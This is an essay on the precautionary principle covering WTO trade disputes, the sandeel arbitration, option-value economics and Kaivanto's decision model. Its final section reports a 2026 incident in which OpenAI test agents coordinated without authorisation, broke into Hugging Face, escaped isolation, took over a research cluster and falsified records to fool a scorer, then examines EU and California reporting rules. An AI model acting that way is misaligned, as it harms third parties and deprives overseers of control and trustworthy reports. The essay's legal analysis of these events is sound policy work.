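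Article 5.7 relaxes these duties. Andrew Lang (2008) calls it an "exemption", following the careful wording of the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes. The Appellate Body has divided the article into four conditions, all of which a measure must meet:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information that is available.
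3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

Article 5.7 has no damage threshold, so a country may act against a mild stomach upset as well as a fatal disease. Its other limits are tighter than those in Principle 15. A measure is provisional, and the country must keep working to replace it with one based on a full assessment.

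### Hormones in beef and bacteria on apples

The United States and Canada challenged the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Community argued that the precautionary principle should influence how the judges read the duty to assess risks. It did not rely on Article 5.7, because it did not regard its ban as provisional.

The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the precautionary principle could not override that duty. The Community had general studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but it had not assessed the risk from residues in meat when the hormones were used as growth promoters. One expert had estimated that the meat might cause about one case of breast cancer per million women, but he had not studied the residues himself, and the judges did not think his estimate alone could support the ban.

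The judges were more accommodating on other points. They accepted that a risk assessment doesn't have to put a number on the risk, and that a government may rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. They also accepted that governments commonly act with caution where people might die.

The dispute over apples showed what "insufficient" means in Article 5.7. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills apple and pear trees, Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a buffer zone and passed three inspections a year. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two centuries, and the evidence indicated that ripe, healthy-looking apples were unlikely to spread it. Japan argued that some uncertainty remained and that Article 5.7 should cover it.

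The Appellate Body disagreed in 2003. It held that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, whether in numbers or in words. Uncertainty about the result does not by itself make the evidence insufficient, because a country can have enough evidence to complete the assessment and still be unsure whether the harm will occur.

Two imaginary beetles illustrate the difference. Entomologists discovered one last year in a shipment of timber, and nobody knows which trees it eats or whether it survives frost. They can't yet assess the risk, so a country may suspend imports of the timber under Article 5.7 while it investigates. They have studied the other beetle for fifty years and estimate that it has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of becoming established within a decade. That range is wide, but it is the result of an assessment, so Article 5.7 does not apply.

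Under Principle 15 both beetles would count if the damage would be serious, because "lack of full scientific certainty" describes both. The country can still act against the second one by adopting a permanent restriction based on the assessment, as long as it restricts trade no more than needed to achieve the country's chosen level of protection. But it can't cite leftover doubts after an assessment has found a negligible risk, as Japan tried to do. Preston and the EU courts would probably have rejected that argument too.

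It is harder to decide what to do when a cautious government doesn't trust an assessment that respected scientists have completed. Several European governments had banned genetically modified crops that the EU had already approved. In 2006 a WTO panel held that they could not rely on Article 5.7, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and so the evidence must have been sufficient for an assessment. That inference was too hasty, because scientists can complete an assessment by filling a gap in the data with an assumption that later turns out to be wrong.

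When the hormones dispute came back two years later, the Appellate Body took a more flexible view. The EU had permanently banned one hormone after new studies and provisionally banned five others under Article 5.7. The panel thought the evidence on those five was sufficient, since international experts had already set safe levels for them, and that only a critical mass of new evidence could make it insufficient. The Appellate Body found this too rigid. It held that new research can make the evidence insufficient if it casts enough doubt on earlier conclusions, even if it doesn't overturn them. It also held that an international standard doesn't by itself make the evidence sufficient, particularly for a country that wants a higher level of protection.

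It did not decide whether the research on the five hormones met this test, so there was never a final ruling on the ban under Article 5.7. The two sides settled in 2009. The EU kept its ban and let in more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to withdraw its retaliatory tariffs in stages.

Scholars disagree about how well this system handles uncertainty. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends most of the Appellate Body's approach, but warns that its tests for sufficient evidence and for an adequate assessment may impair a country's right to choose its own level of protection. Islam (2021), in *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization*, argues more broadly that the agreement treats scientific evidence as conclusive and ignores the limits of science. This is a fair criticism of the biotech ruling, but it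 fits the 2008 decision less well, because the judges there accepted that settled science can become unsettled.

Environmental and trade law could in principle impose conflicting obligations on a country. Suppose there are plausible indications that imported bait fish carry a virus that could spread to wild stocks. Due diligence forbids the government to ignore the risk, but trade law may forbid it to ban the bait. In practice, the government can usually comply with both. If scientists know too little to assess the risk, Article 5.7 allows a temporary ban. If they know enough, the government can carry out the assessment, which due diligence probably requires anyway.

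### Sandeels

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) addressed both the evidence for a UK ban on sandeel fishing and the ban's proportionality. According to the UK Government's *Government response*, ministers in London and Edinburgh decided in March 2024 to close UK waters of the North Sea to fishing for sandeel, a small fish, mainly to protect vulnerable seabirds. The EU, whose boats had a right to fish there, challenged the ban under the post-Brexit trade agreement.

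The agreement defines the precautionary approach without a damage threshold. The absence of adequate scientific information "does not justify postponing or failing to take" measures to conserve fish and their environment. "Failing to take" covers a government that never acts at all, whereas *Third Leg of the Tripod* had to argue that Rio covers this case. But the agreement also requires fisheries measures to rest on the "best available scientific advice", so the UK could not rely only on a gap in the science.

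The tribunal held that such advice must be objective, transparent and based on evidence, and must follow a rigorous method. "Best" means the best advice a government had or could reasonably have obtained. A challenger can produce better advice or show that the existing advice is too flawed to qualify.

The EU tried to find such flaws in a computer model of the North Sea's food web, which British government scientists had used to predict the effects of a ban. For this they needed to know what share of the sandeel catch came from UK waters. They put it at 58 per cent, but had left out Norwegian catches, and the EU said the correct figure was 39 per cent.

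The tribunal agreed that the scientists could have used a more rigorous method and had probably overestimated the benefits. But when the scientists also ran the model with a share of 38 per cent, it still predicted that the ban would increase seabirds, by 4 per cent instead of 7. The tribunal therefore found that the flaw alone did not disqualify the advice, and it unanimously dismissed the claim about the science (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025).

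The UK also argued, as a fallback, that precaution would justify the ban even if the advice was inadequate. The EU answered that a government can't use precaution to make up for advice it could have obtained but didn't. The UK conceded part of this at the hearing, accepting that a government can't invoke precaution in good faith after deciding not to look for readily available information. The tribunal didn't need to decide the rest, because the advice was adequate. The concession is sensible and matches the duty to seek information in Article 5.7 and the 2025 climate opinion.

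The tribunal found the ban proportionate in Scottish waters but disproportionate in English ones, and both sides claimed victory (Wolters Kluwer, *Sandeels and Sovereignty*). The agreement obliges each party to "have regard to" proportionality when deciding on a measure, so the tribunal had to examine how each decision had weighed the benefits against the costs. LexisNexis' *EU–UK TCA arbitration upholds North Sea sandeel ban* (2025) describes the English breach as procedural. If that is right, the UK might be able to keep the same ban after weighing its costs properly. EU Reporter (2025) stresses instead that the UK had breached its duty to give EU boats full access and had to comply immediately.

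### Is the principle customary law?

In the hormones case, the European Community argued that the precautionary principle was already customary law, or at least a general principle of law. The United States called it an "approach" and denied that it was customary law. Canada thought it was still emerging. The Appellate Body considered it unnecessary, and probably unwise, to decide the question, and the biotech panel declined for similar reasons in 2006.

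The judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea have been slightly bolder. In 2011 the tribunal's seabed chamber saw "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", referring to the precautionary approach. In 2024 the full tribunal quoted that sentence but did not say that the approach had become customary law.

In 2025 the International Court of Justice also stopped short of calling precaution a customary rule. It identified two customary duties that apply to climate change, to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. It listed precaution separately, as a guiding principle, and said that such principles are not standalone obligations within the climate treaties. The judges had clearly thought about the status of each item, because they left the "polluter pays" principle out of the applicable law, so this was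 the obvious place to call precaution a customary rule if they considered it one.

Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale argued in 1997 that precaution had become customary law, citing the many treaties and declarations that contain it. De Sadeleer, more cautiously, thinks it may have become so at least regionally. Daniel Bodansky has long been sceptical, partly because the principle is too vague for a state to know what it must do. The differences between treaties support him, since states that agreed to different damage thresholds have not obviously accepted the same rule. But vagueness can't be decisive, because due diligence, which the seabed chamber itself called a "variable concept", is just as vague and is securely part of customary law.

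Due diligence may also make the dispute over whether precaution is itself customary law less important. The International Court of Justice treats the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as custom, and says that precaution guides how much care the duty requires. A state that has signed none of the precautionary treaties would therefore still breach customary law if it ignored plausible indications that a factory might poison its neighbour's river. It would not have to prove the factory safe, because the Court held in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

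## Why irreversible harm might justify acting on weaker evidence

The Rio Declaration lists "irreversible" beside "serious" as a separate ground for precaution, and judges in Sydney and Luxembourg gave weight to how hard a harm would be to undo. The legal texts rarely explain why permanence should count in addition to size. Economists had offered an explanation in 1974 that depends as much on learning as on how bad the harm is.

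Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities keep the forest, they can still log it if they later find that few people value it, but if they log it, they can't put it back if they later find that people valued it highly. An ordinary comparison of benefits leaves out this loss of the chance to use what people learn later. Arrow and Fisher wanted the expected benefits of such a decision "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. The trees at Brown Mountain had option value because VicForests could still have sold them after the surveys.

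In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, published the same year, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis calls the value of waiting to learn more before an irreversible choice "quasi-option value", because some economists had already used "option value" for what people would pay to keep the chance of, say, visiting a forest one day.

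### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to stock a lake with a fast-growing foreign fish. There is a 90 per cent chance that the fish will live alongside the native species, in which case the project gains $100 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that it will wipe them out for good, a loss of $800 million. Releasing the fish now has an expected value of $10 million, so planners who go by averages would release it.

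A year of tank experiments would show whether the fish is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the gain by $15 million. The authorities would then allow the release only if the fish was safe, so waiting has an expected value of $76.5 million. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $80 million and gives up an average of only $13.5 million in gains. The table shows what happens if the harm is repairable, or if the experiments are useless (all figures in millions of dollars).

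| Case | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm; the experiments settle the question | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10 | 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 |
| Harm that people can repair, for a net loss of 50; the experiments settle the question | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 | 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 |
| Permanent harm; the experiments teach nothing | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10 | 0.9 × 85 − 0.1 × 800 = −3.5 |

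If people can net out the foreign fish and restock the lake, the authorities can release the fish, see what happens and correct a mistake fairly cheaply, so the experiments are not worth the delay. If the authorities learn nothing from a year of experiments, they must either release the fish at an expected loss or abandon a project that was worth $10 million a year earlier.

The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a pause requires. Let p be the probability that the fish is dangerous. If the harm is permanent and the experiments would settle the question, waiting is better than releasing now when 800p is greater than 15(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 1.8 per cent. If people can repair the harm for 50, p has to be above about 23 per cent. The authorities can therefore justify the same year's delay on much weaker evidence when the harm is permanent.

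Waiting can be worthwhile even if the experiments aren't conclusive. If they never raised a false alarm but detected a dangerous fish only one time in five, waiting would still be worth $12.5 million, slightly more than releasing the fish now.

### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An investor might similarly buy land whose gold is too expensive to mine today, in case the cost of mining falls. In the lake example, the price of the option is the $15 million that the delay costs if the fish turns out to be safe.

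Buying an option can also mean acting at once. The American judge Richard Posner defends early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as a way to buy the option of stopping or slowing global warming later at a lower cost. The gases accumulate and some stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better evidence loses the chance to act at that lower cost. Here the precaution is spending money now, whereas with the fish it is holding back. "Wait until we know more" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean postponing either the dangerous activity or the measure against it.

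Under Sunstein's other rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. These precautions can make sense even if nobody expects to learn more about the risk. Suppose the tank experiments are useless, but for $20 million the company could install barriers that would halve the damage if the fish turned out to be dangerous. Releasing the fish with barriers is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 − 20, or $30 million, compared with $10 million without them.

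Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible", the loss of options and the loss of something unique. If tigers die out, people lose the option of seeing one, but they also lose something that no sum of money or other animal can replace. Sunstein argues that people misunderstand such things if they measure them on the same scale as money, though he doesn't claim that they are infinitely valuable. He thinks option value fits climate change best, and uniqueness fits extinction. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, draws the same distinction and says that irreversibility also matters in public health and medicine.

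Only the argument from lost options gives a way to work out how much more to spend on precautions. Sunstein calls the extra amount an "irreversibility premium", and concedes that uniqueness doesn't imply any particular policy. If the native fish live nowhere else, that is a reason to care more about them, which is close to Persson's point about irreplaceable things, but a judge can't work out from it how much evidence of danger to demand.

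### How large the loss must be

Sunstein takes environmentalists to mean by "irreversible" a large, harmful environmental change that is permanent or nearly so. Taken literally, the word would cover everything, because nobody can get time back. His examples include spending an afternoon on tennis instead of work and losing a wisdom tooth. Even the narrower meaning has no sharp boundary, so it is usually more useful to ask how long, difficult and expensive reversing the damage would be, which is one of the factors Preston lists in *Telstra*.

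American courts deciding on temporary injunctions have a similar rule. They require a likelihood of "irreparable harm", but Sunstein notes that the harm must also be serious. Permanence may therefore matter only because it makes a harm worse. If air pollution kills 200 people a year, nobody can reverse the deaths, but that is simply part of why killing people is worse than making them ill. Sunstein accepts that if irreversibility mattered only in this way, his principle for irreversible harm would be part of the one for catastrophic or significant harm.

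Option value makes permanence matter separately from the size of the harm, because authorities can act on what they learn only while they can still prevent some of the damage. Suppose one dangerous fish destroys $800 million of native stock as soon as it enters the lake. Another does $80 million of damage a year for ten years, but people can remove it at any time for almost nothing. Both cost $800 million if nobody intervenes. But if the authorities can spot the slow damage within a year and remove the fish, they lose only $80 million. Releasing the slower fish at once is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 80, or $82 million, which is more than the $76.5 million from waiting.

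This is also a good reason for laws that require officials to investigate before they commit themselves. The US National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposal would involve. Courts have required agencies to complete the study while they can still change their minds. The study takes time and money, but mistakenly building a road through a wilderness would be a much greater loss.

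### When delay is irreversible too

Precaution can also cause permanent losses. In Sunstein's example, if a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody can go back and supply the oil that people would have used in those years. Precautions can require sunk costs, or money that can't be recovered. If a factory installs filters for a pollutant that turns out to be harmless, it can't resell them for what they cost.

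Economists use option value to explain why a firm might delay building a factory until it knows more about demand. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this business version relates to the 1974 environmental one. For pollution filters, the business version gives a reason to wait before installing them, whereas the environmental version gives a reason to install them soon. Anyone who cites option value in favour of a precaution therefore has to consider the options that the precaution would remove.

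Saphores and Carr studied a pollutant that accumulates and causes costly damage over a long time. Both the damage and the investment in cutting emissions are irreversible, so they find no simple rule in favour of early action when the uncertainty is small. When the uncertainty is large enough, they find that the authorities should cut emissions immediately. This supports precaution where scientists know least, but the result concerns one kind of pollutant and doesn't cover every uncertain technology.

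The calculation can also favor acting immediately when lives are at stake. Suppose the figures in the lake example were lives, and the project was a vaccine that would save 100 people if it worked and kill 800 if it had a hidden defect. Waiting a year for trial results would mean losing 15 of the 100 lives. Those deaths would be irreversible, but waiting would still be right because it avoids 80 expected deaths. If an epidemic would be nearly over within the year, however, waiting might mean losing 90 of the 100 lives. Waiting would then save only 0.9 × 10, or 9, lives on average, while using the vaccine now would save a net 10.

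Sunstein accepts that his objection to the Wingspread statement also applies to his own principle for irreversible harm, since cutting coal use may mean more nuclear power, which could also do permanent damage. He responds by comparing how large and how likely the losses are on both sides. For climate change, he concludes that the permanent damage justifies greater investment in cutting emissions, even though nobody can recover the money. This approach is sensible, but it means that showing a harm is irreversible can't settle a dispute unless someone also examines the losses from delay.

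### When people can learn only from use

Option value also depends on what people can learn during the delay. Tank experiments might show whether a fish eats the eggs of native species, but some effects may appear only in a real lake. The authorities could keep the fish out for ten years without learning anything useful about those effects.

A small trial may solve this. Suppose the company first puts the fish in an isolated pond that contains a tenth of the native stock, and the trial reveals any danger within a year. If the trial costs the same $15 million in delayed gains, it is worth 0.9 × 85 − 0.1 × 80, or $68.5 million, which is much better than releasing the fish everywhere at once.

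But suppose the pond floods into the lake every spring, and a few escaped fish would soon breed and fill the lake. Even a small trial then risks the full $800 million loss, and is worth −$3.5 million. Starting small helps only if the harm also stays small until someone notices it. The New Zealand court's condition deals with this problem by requiring good evidence that adaptive management will control the remaining risk.

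### Kaivanto's two errors

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) combines many of these considerations in one model. Kim Kaivanto, of Lancaster University, wrote it for the debate about regulating AI, in which some people invoke precaution and others an "innovation principle". In its mild form, the innovation principle requires regulators to count what society loses if they block a useful product. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with Rio's version of precaution, because a regulator can err by blocking a safe technology or by admitting a harmful one, and should weigh the losses from both errors.

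In the simplest case, science can't yet help to tell safe products from harmful ones. Let p be the probability that a technology is harmful, B the cost of wrongly blocking it and A the cost of wrongly allowing it. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, and allowing has an expected cost of p × A. Restriction is right when pA is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as:

p > B / (A + B)

If wrongly blocking the fish loses 100 and wrongly allowing it loses 800, the threshold is 100/900, or one in nine. The 10 per cent risk in the lake example is just below that, so releasing the fish was worth slightly more than giving up the project. If people could repair the harm for 50, the threshold would be 100/150, or two in three. Both thresholds are higher than the 1.8 and 23 per cent calculated earlier because banning the fish loses the whole gain of 100, whereas delaying its release by a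 year loses only 15.

Usually science does offer some help. In Kaivanto's model, a study gives each product a score, and harmful products tend to score higher. The regulator blocks any product above a cutoff. The best cutoff is the score at which the following equation holds:

(probability of that score if harmful) / (probability of that score if safe) = (1 − p)B / pA

For the fish, the right-hand side is 90/80, or 1.125, so a result only slightly more likely from a dangerous fish than from a safe one is enough to justify a ban. If the harm were repairable for 50, the right-hand side would be 90/5, and the result would have to be 18 times as likely from a dangerous fish. In this example, permanent harm justifies a ban on weaker evidence only because it leaves a larger loss after any repair.

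Kaivanto compares the regulator's options to traffic lights. At a red light, wrongly allowing an activity would be so much worse than wrongly restricting it that almost any study result would lead to restriction, so there is no reason to wait for one. At a green light, almost any result would lead to approval. Amber covers the cases in between, where the regulator should wait and monitor.

The width of the amber range depends on how well studies distinguish harmful products from safe ones. Suppose the two groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, so that many harmful and safe products score alike. Count the light as red when even a safe product would fail 99 times in 100, and as green when even a harmful one would pass 99 times in 100. With costs of 100 and 800, the amber range then runs from a probability of harm of about 0.7 per cent to about 68 per cent. If the studies can't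 distinguish harmful products from safe ones at all, the amber range disappears, and the regulator should restrict a product when its probability of harm is above one in nine and allow it when the probability is lower. Kaivanto uses this last case to explain polarisation over AI, arguing that people who don't trust the science rely entirely on their own view of the costs, so some want to remove every restriction and others want to shut the technology down.

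The calculation also includes the risks of the restriction itself. When governments phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some warm the climate. Suppose a ban on the foreign fish would cause other harm worth 50, whether or not the fish was dangerous. The loss from wrongly blocking it would then rise to 150, the saving from rightly blocking it would fall to 750, and the threshold would rise from one in nine to one in six.

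The threshold also depends on which restriction the regulator is considering, so Kaivanto argues that the regulator must specify the measure before deciding whether precaution is justified. Suppose a rule about how to transport the fish costs 5 if it proves unnecessary, and would reduce the damage by 200 if the fish is dangerous. The threshold for that rule is 5/205, or about 2.4 per cent. EU courts similarly use proportionality to let regulators take mild measures on evidence that would not support a ban. If several measures are justified, Kaivanto would choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

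The model adds option value to the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful activity, which lowers the threshold for acting. Kaivanto also reports work from 2000 by Gollier and colleagues on whether greater scientific uncertainty should make society more cautious when harmful substances accumulate. They could guarantee that it should, but only under certain assumptions. One sufficient condition is that people's "prudence", meaning how strongly an uncertain future makes them save, is at least twice as strong as their aversion to risk on the scales economists use.

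A large enough loss pushes the probability needed to justify a ban close to zero. If the loss from the dangerous fish were 80,000 instead of 800, a ban would be right at a probability of about one in 800, and nobody can estimate a probability that small for an animal they barely understand. If the loss were infinite, any possibility of it would justify a ban, which is the flaw in Manson's catastrophe principle. Kaivanto avoids the infinite case by allowing only finite losses that people are willing to trade against each other. This leaves out anyone who regards a species as sacred. Regulators would also still need the courts' minimum standard of evidence to decide which remote threats deserve a probability in the first place.

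### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with exemptions from the usual rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 for financial technology in 57 countries. In May 2024 the British medicines regulator launched another, called AI Airlock, for medical devices that use AI.

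In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox works like the isolated pond. If a firm tests a loan-approval program on 500 customers, wrongly allowing it does much less harm than it would nationwide, so a product that would otherwise get a red light can start at amber. The trial also helps the regulator learn what the product does and how much harm an error would cause. This is a good argument for sandboxes in principle, but there is little evidence yet on whether they improve regulation, and what exists shows mainly that they help participating firms.

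Kaivanto thinks regulatory sandboxes are unsuitable for general-purpose AI models. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a loan-approval program, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, and some of its users will be careless or malicious. These models also spread easily across borders, and people can run some of them on their own computers. So nobody can list the possible errors and how bad each would be, as the decision model requires.

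This objection is convincing against sandboxes, because a trial limits the damage only if the regulator controls where people use the product. It is less convincing against the formula, which can work with rough limits. If wrongly allowing a technology would be at least 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, restriction is right at a 1 per cent probability of harm, even if the regulator can't put an exact figure on either mistake. Getting people to agree on that ratio is difficult, and Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups will dispute the costs and probabilities in the model.

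## The Hugging Face intrusion and the harm thresholds in AI laws

Rio's conditions cover AI only by analogy, but some legislatures have written damage thresholds for AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI in July 2025. California and New York have since passed reporting laws too. The EU and American laws set thresholds for how serious an event must be before a developer has to report it to the authorities. In 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and most of these thresholds did not clearly cover what the agents had done.

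### The break-in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do it. OpenAI was giving them a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 per cent were among those 198.

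OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, so they should not have been able to discuss anything. The evaluation group METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, some of which had reasoned that the attack was outside their task.

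They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most already had the right code but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have obtained it in the intended way. Some falsified records of their own actions for the same reason, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. METR warns that a small part of the activity is missing from its data, and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to read the rest.

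The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and internal passwords. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and changed the passwords. It found no sign of changes to public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also broke into an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

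Nobody has reported an injury or physical damage. Hugging Face could repair most of the harm, but some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can make people forget what they have read. That loss is strictly irreversible but fairly small, like the boulder crushed for gravel in Sandin's example.

OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool sent an alert on 27 June. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which calls the episode a "warning shot", connected the attack to its own agents four days later.

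### Four kinds of harm in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, makes developers of the most powerful models report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
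- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of how critical infrastructure is managed or operates;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* compares the intrusion with this list and finds a poor fit. The public record shows no injury and no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law. The remaining category, harm to property, seems to mean harm to physical objects, at least where the definition applies to AI systems. On a literal reading of the list, OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

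LawAI traces the problem to how lawmakers drafted the Act. They first wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models, which people can build into many systems. They did not write a new definition of a serious incident for these models.

The infrastructure clause has a further weakness because it requires disruption to be both serious and irreversible, a combination that also narrows France's Charter for the Environment. Suppose agents shut down a regional power grid for three days, nobody dies, and engineers restore it completely. The disruption is serious but not irreversible in any ordinary sense, so the clause seems not to apply.

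According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has complained that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The Commission drafted guidance on them in 2025, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft covers only "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the Act. It does not cover reports about general-purpose models.

### Adding cyberattacks to the list

For those models, the Commission's guidelines address the problem differently, by treating "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a secure environment, including by the model itself.

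The EU's Code of Practice contains similar wording. Developers can sign the Code's commitments to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so. Signatories must report when their model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach. They must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

The guidelines could still be read as covering attacks on a model but not attacks by one. LawAI replies that a model that copies itself to an outside system is the attacker, so the guidelines must cover at least some attacks by models. The Code is clearer, since it lists cyber offence by models among the risks that signatories must address. Even under the narrow reading of the guidelines, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster might count if that cluster is part of the model's infrastructure.

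Neither text defines a "serious" breach. LawAI suggests looking at how many agents took part, how they escaped their isolation, and whether they falsified their records. These factors concern the models' behavior, whereas the Act's four results all concern the damage. LawAI's approach might therefore classify an attack by 700 agents that does little harm as serious, but not a leak of far more private data by one careless agent. That is a sensible way to measure seriousness if the purpose is to warn regulators about dangerous models, but it differs from the Act's test.

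The guidelines and the Code don't bind the courts. LawAI expects the purpose of the reporting duty to count in favour of the guidelines and the Code, because the Court of Justice considers a law's aims and context as well as its wording. A company facing a fine would argue that the legislature listed four results and that a cyberattack is not one of them. That is a strong argument, and amending the definition would be safer than relying on the Court to extend it.

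It is also unclear whether the Act covers the models involved. Broadly, it applies to models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model behind most of the attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If only the internal model had taken part, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

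OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion, but it had not reported an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of software packages with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to stay silent. But while the definition is this unclear, a developer can still fail to report an incident and later say that it read the Act literally.

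### California's critical safety incidents

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), signed into law on 29 September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. LawAI divides these incidents into four categories.

| Category | What must have happened | The July intrusion |
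|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights (the model's parameters) | Someone has died or suffered bodily injury as a result | Not covered |
| Loss of control of a model | Someone has died or suffered bodily injury as a result | Not covered, since nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic harm | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Not covered |
| Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls | The behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

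Hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without anyone's direction, but OpenAI would not have to report the attack under the second category because nobody was hurt. The $1 billion threshold leaves another large gap, since an agent's cyberattack could cost a chain of warehouses $900 million without injuring anyone and still fall outside the first three categories.

Only the deception category might cover the intrusion. The agents falsified records to fool a scorer, and OpenAI could dispute whether that amounts to subverting its controls. It would also have to judge whether the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The company's own phrase "warning shot" suggests that it did, though the damage was modest. LawAI thinks a developer can't make that judgement with confidence. A company that would rather not report an incident can therefore usually find a reason not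 to.

SB 53 also has a faster procedure for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which the developer must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The rule covers harm that has not yet occurred, but only once there has been a critical safety incident. If thieves steal a model's weights, for example, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when they injure someone with the model's help. The developer then has 24 hours to warn the authorities if others are in imminent danger. Before that first injury, the 24-hour rule does not apply, however great the danger.

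### The amendments LawAI proposes

A state executive order has since told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law. They must include an updated definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI's main proposal is to make four events reportable whether or not they do any harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their theft or alteration;
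- a model getting around its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

People can observe these events, so a developer would not have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe before deciding whether to report. LawAI would also require developers to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributes, for instance through a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers would have to report near misses too, and to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they have no incentive to avoid looking for them.

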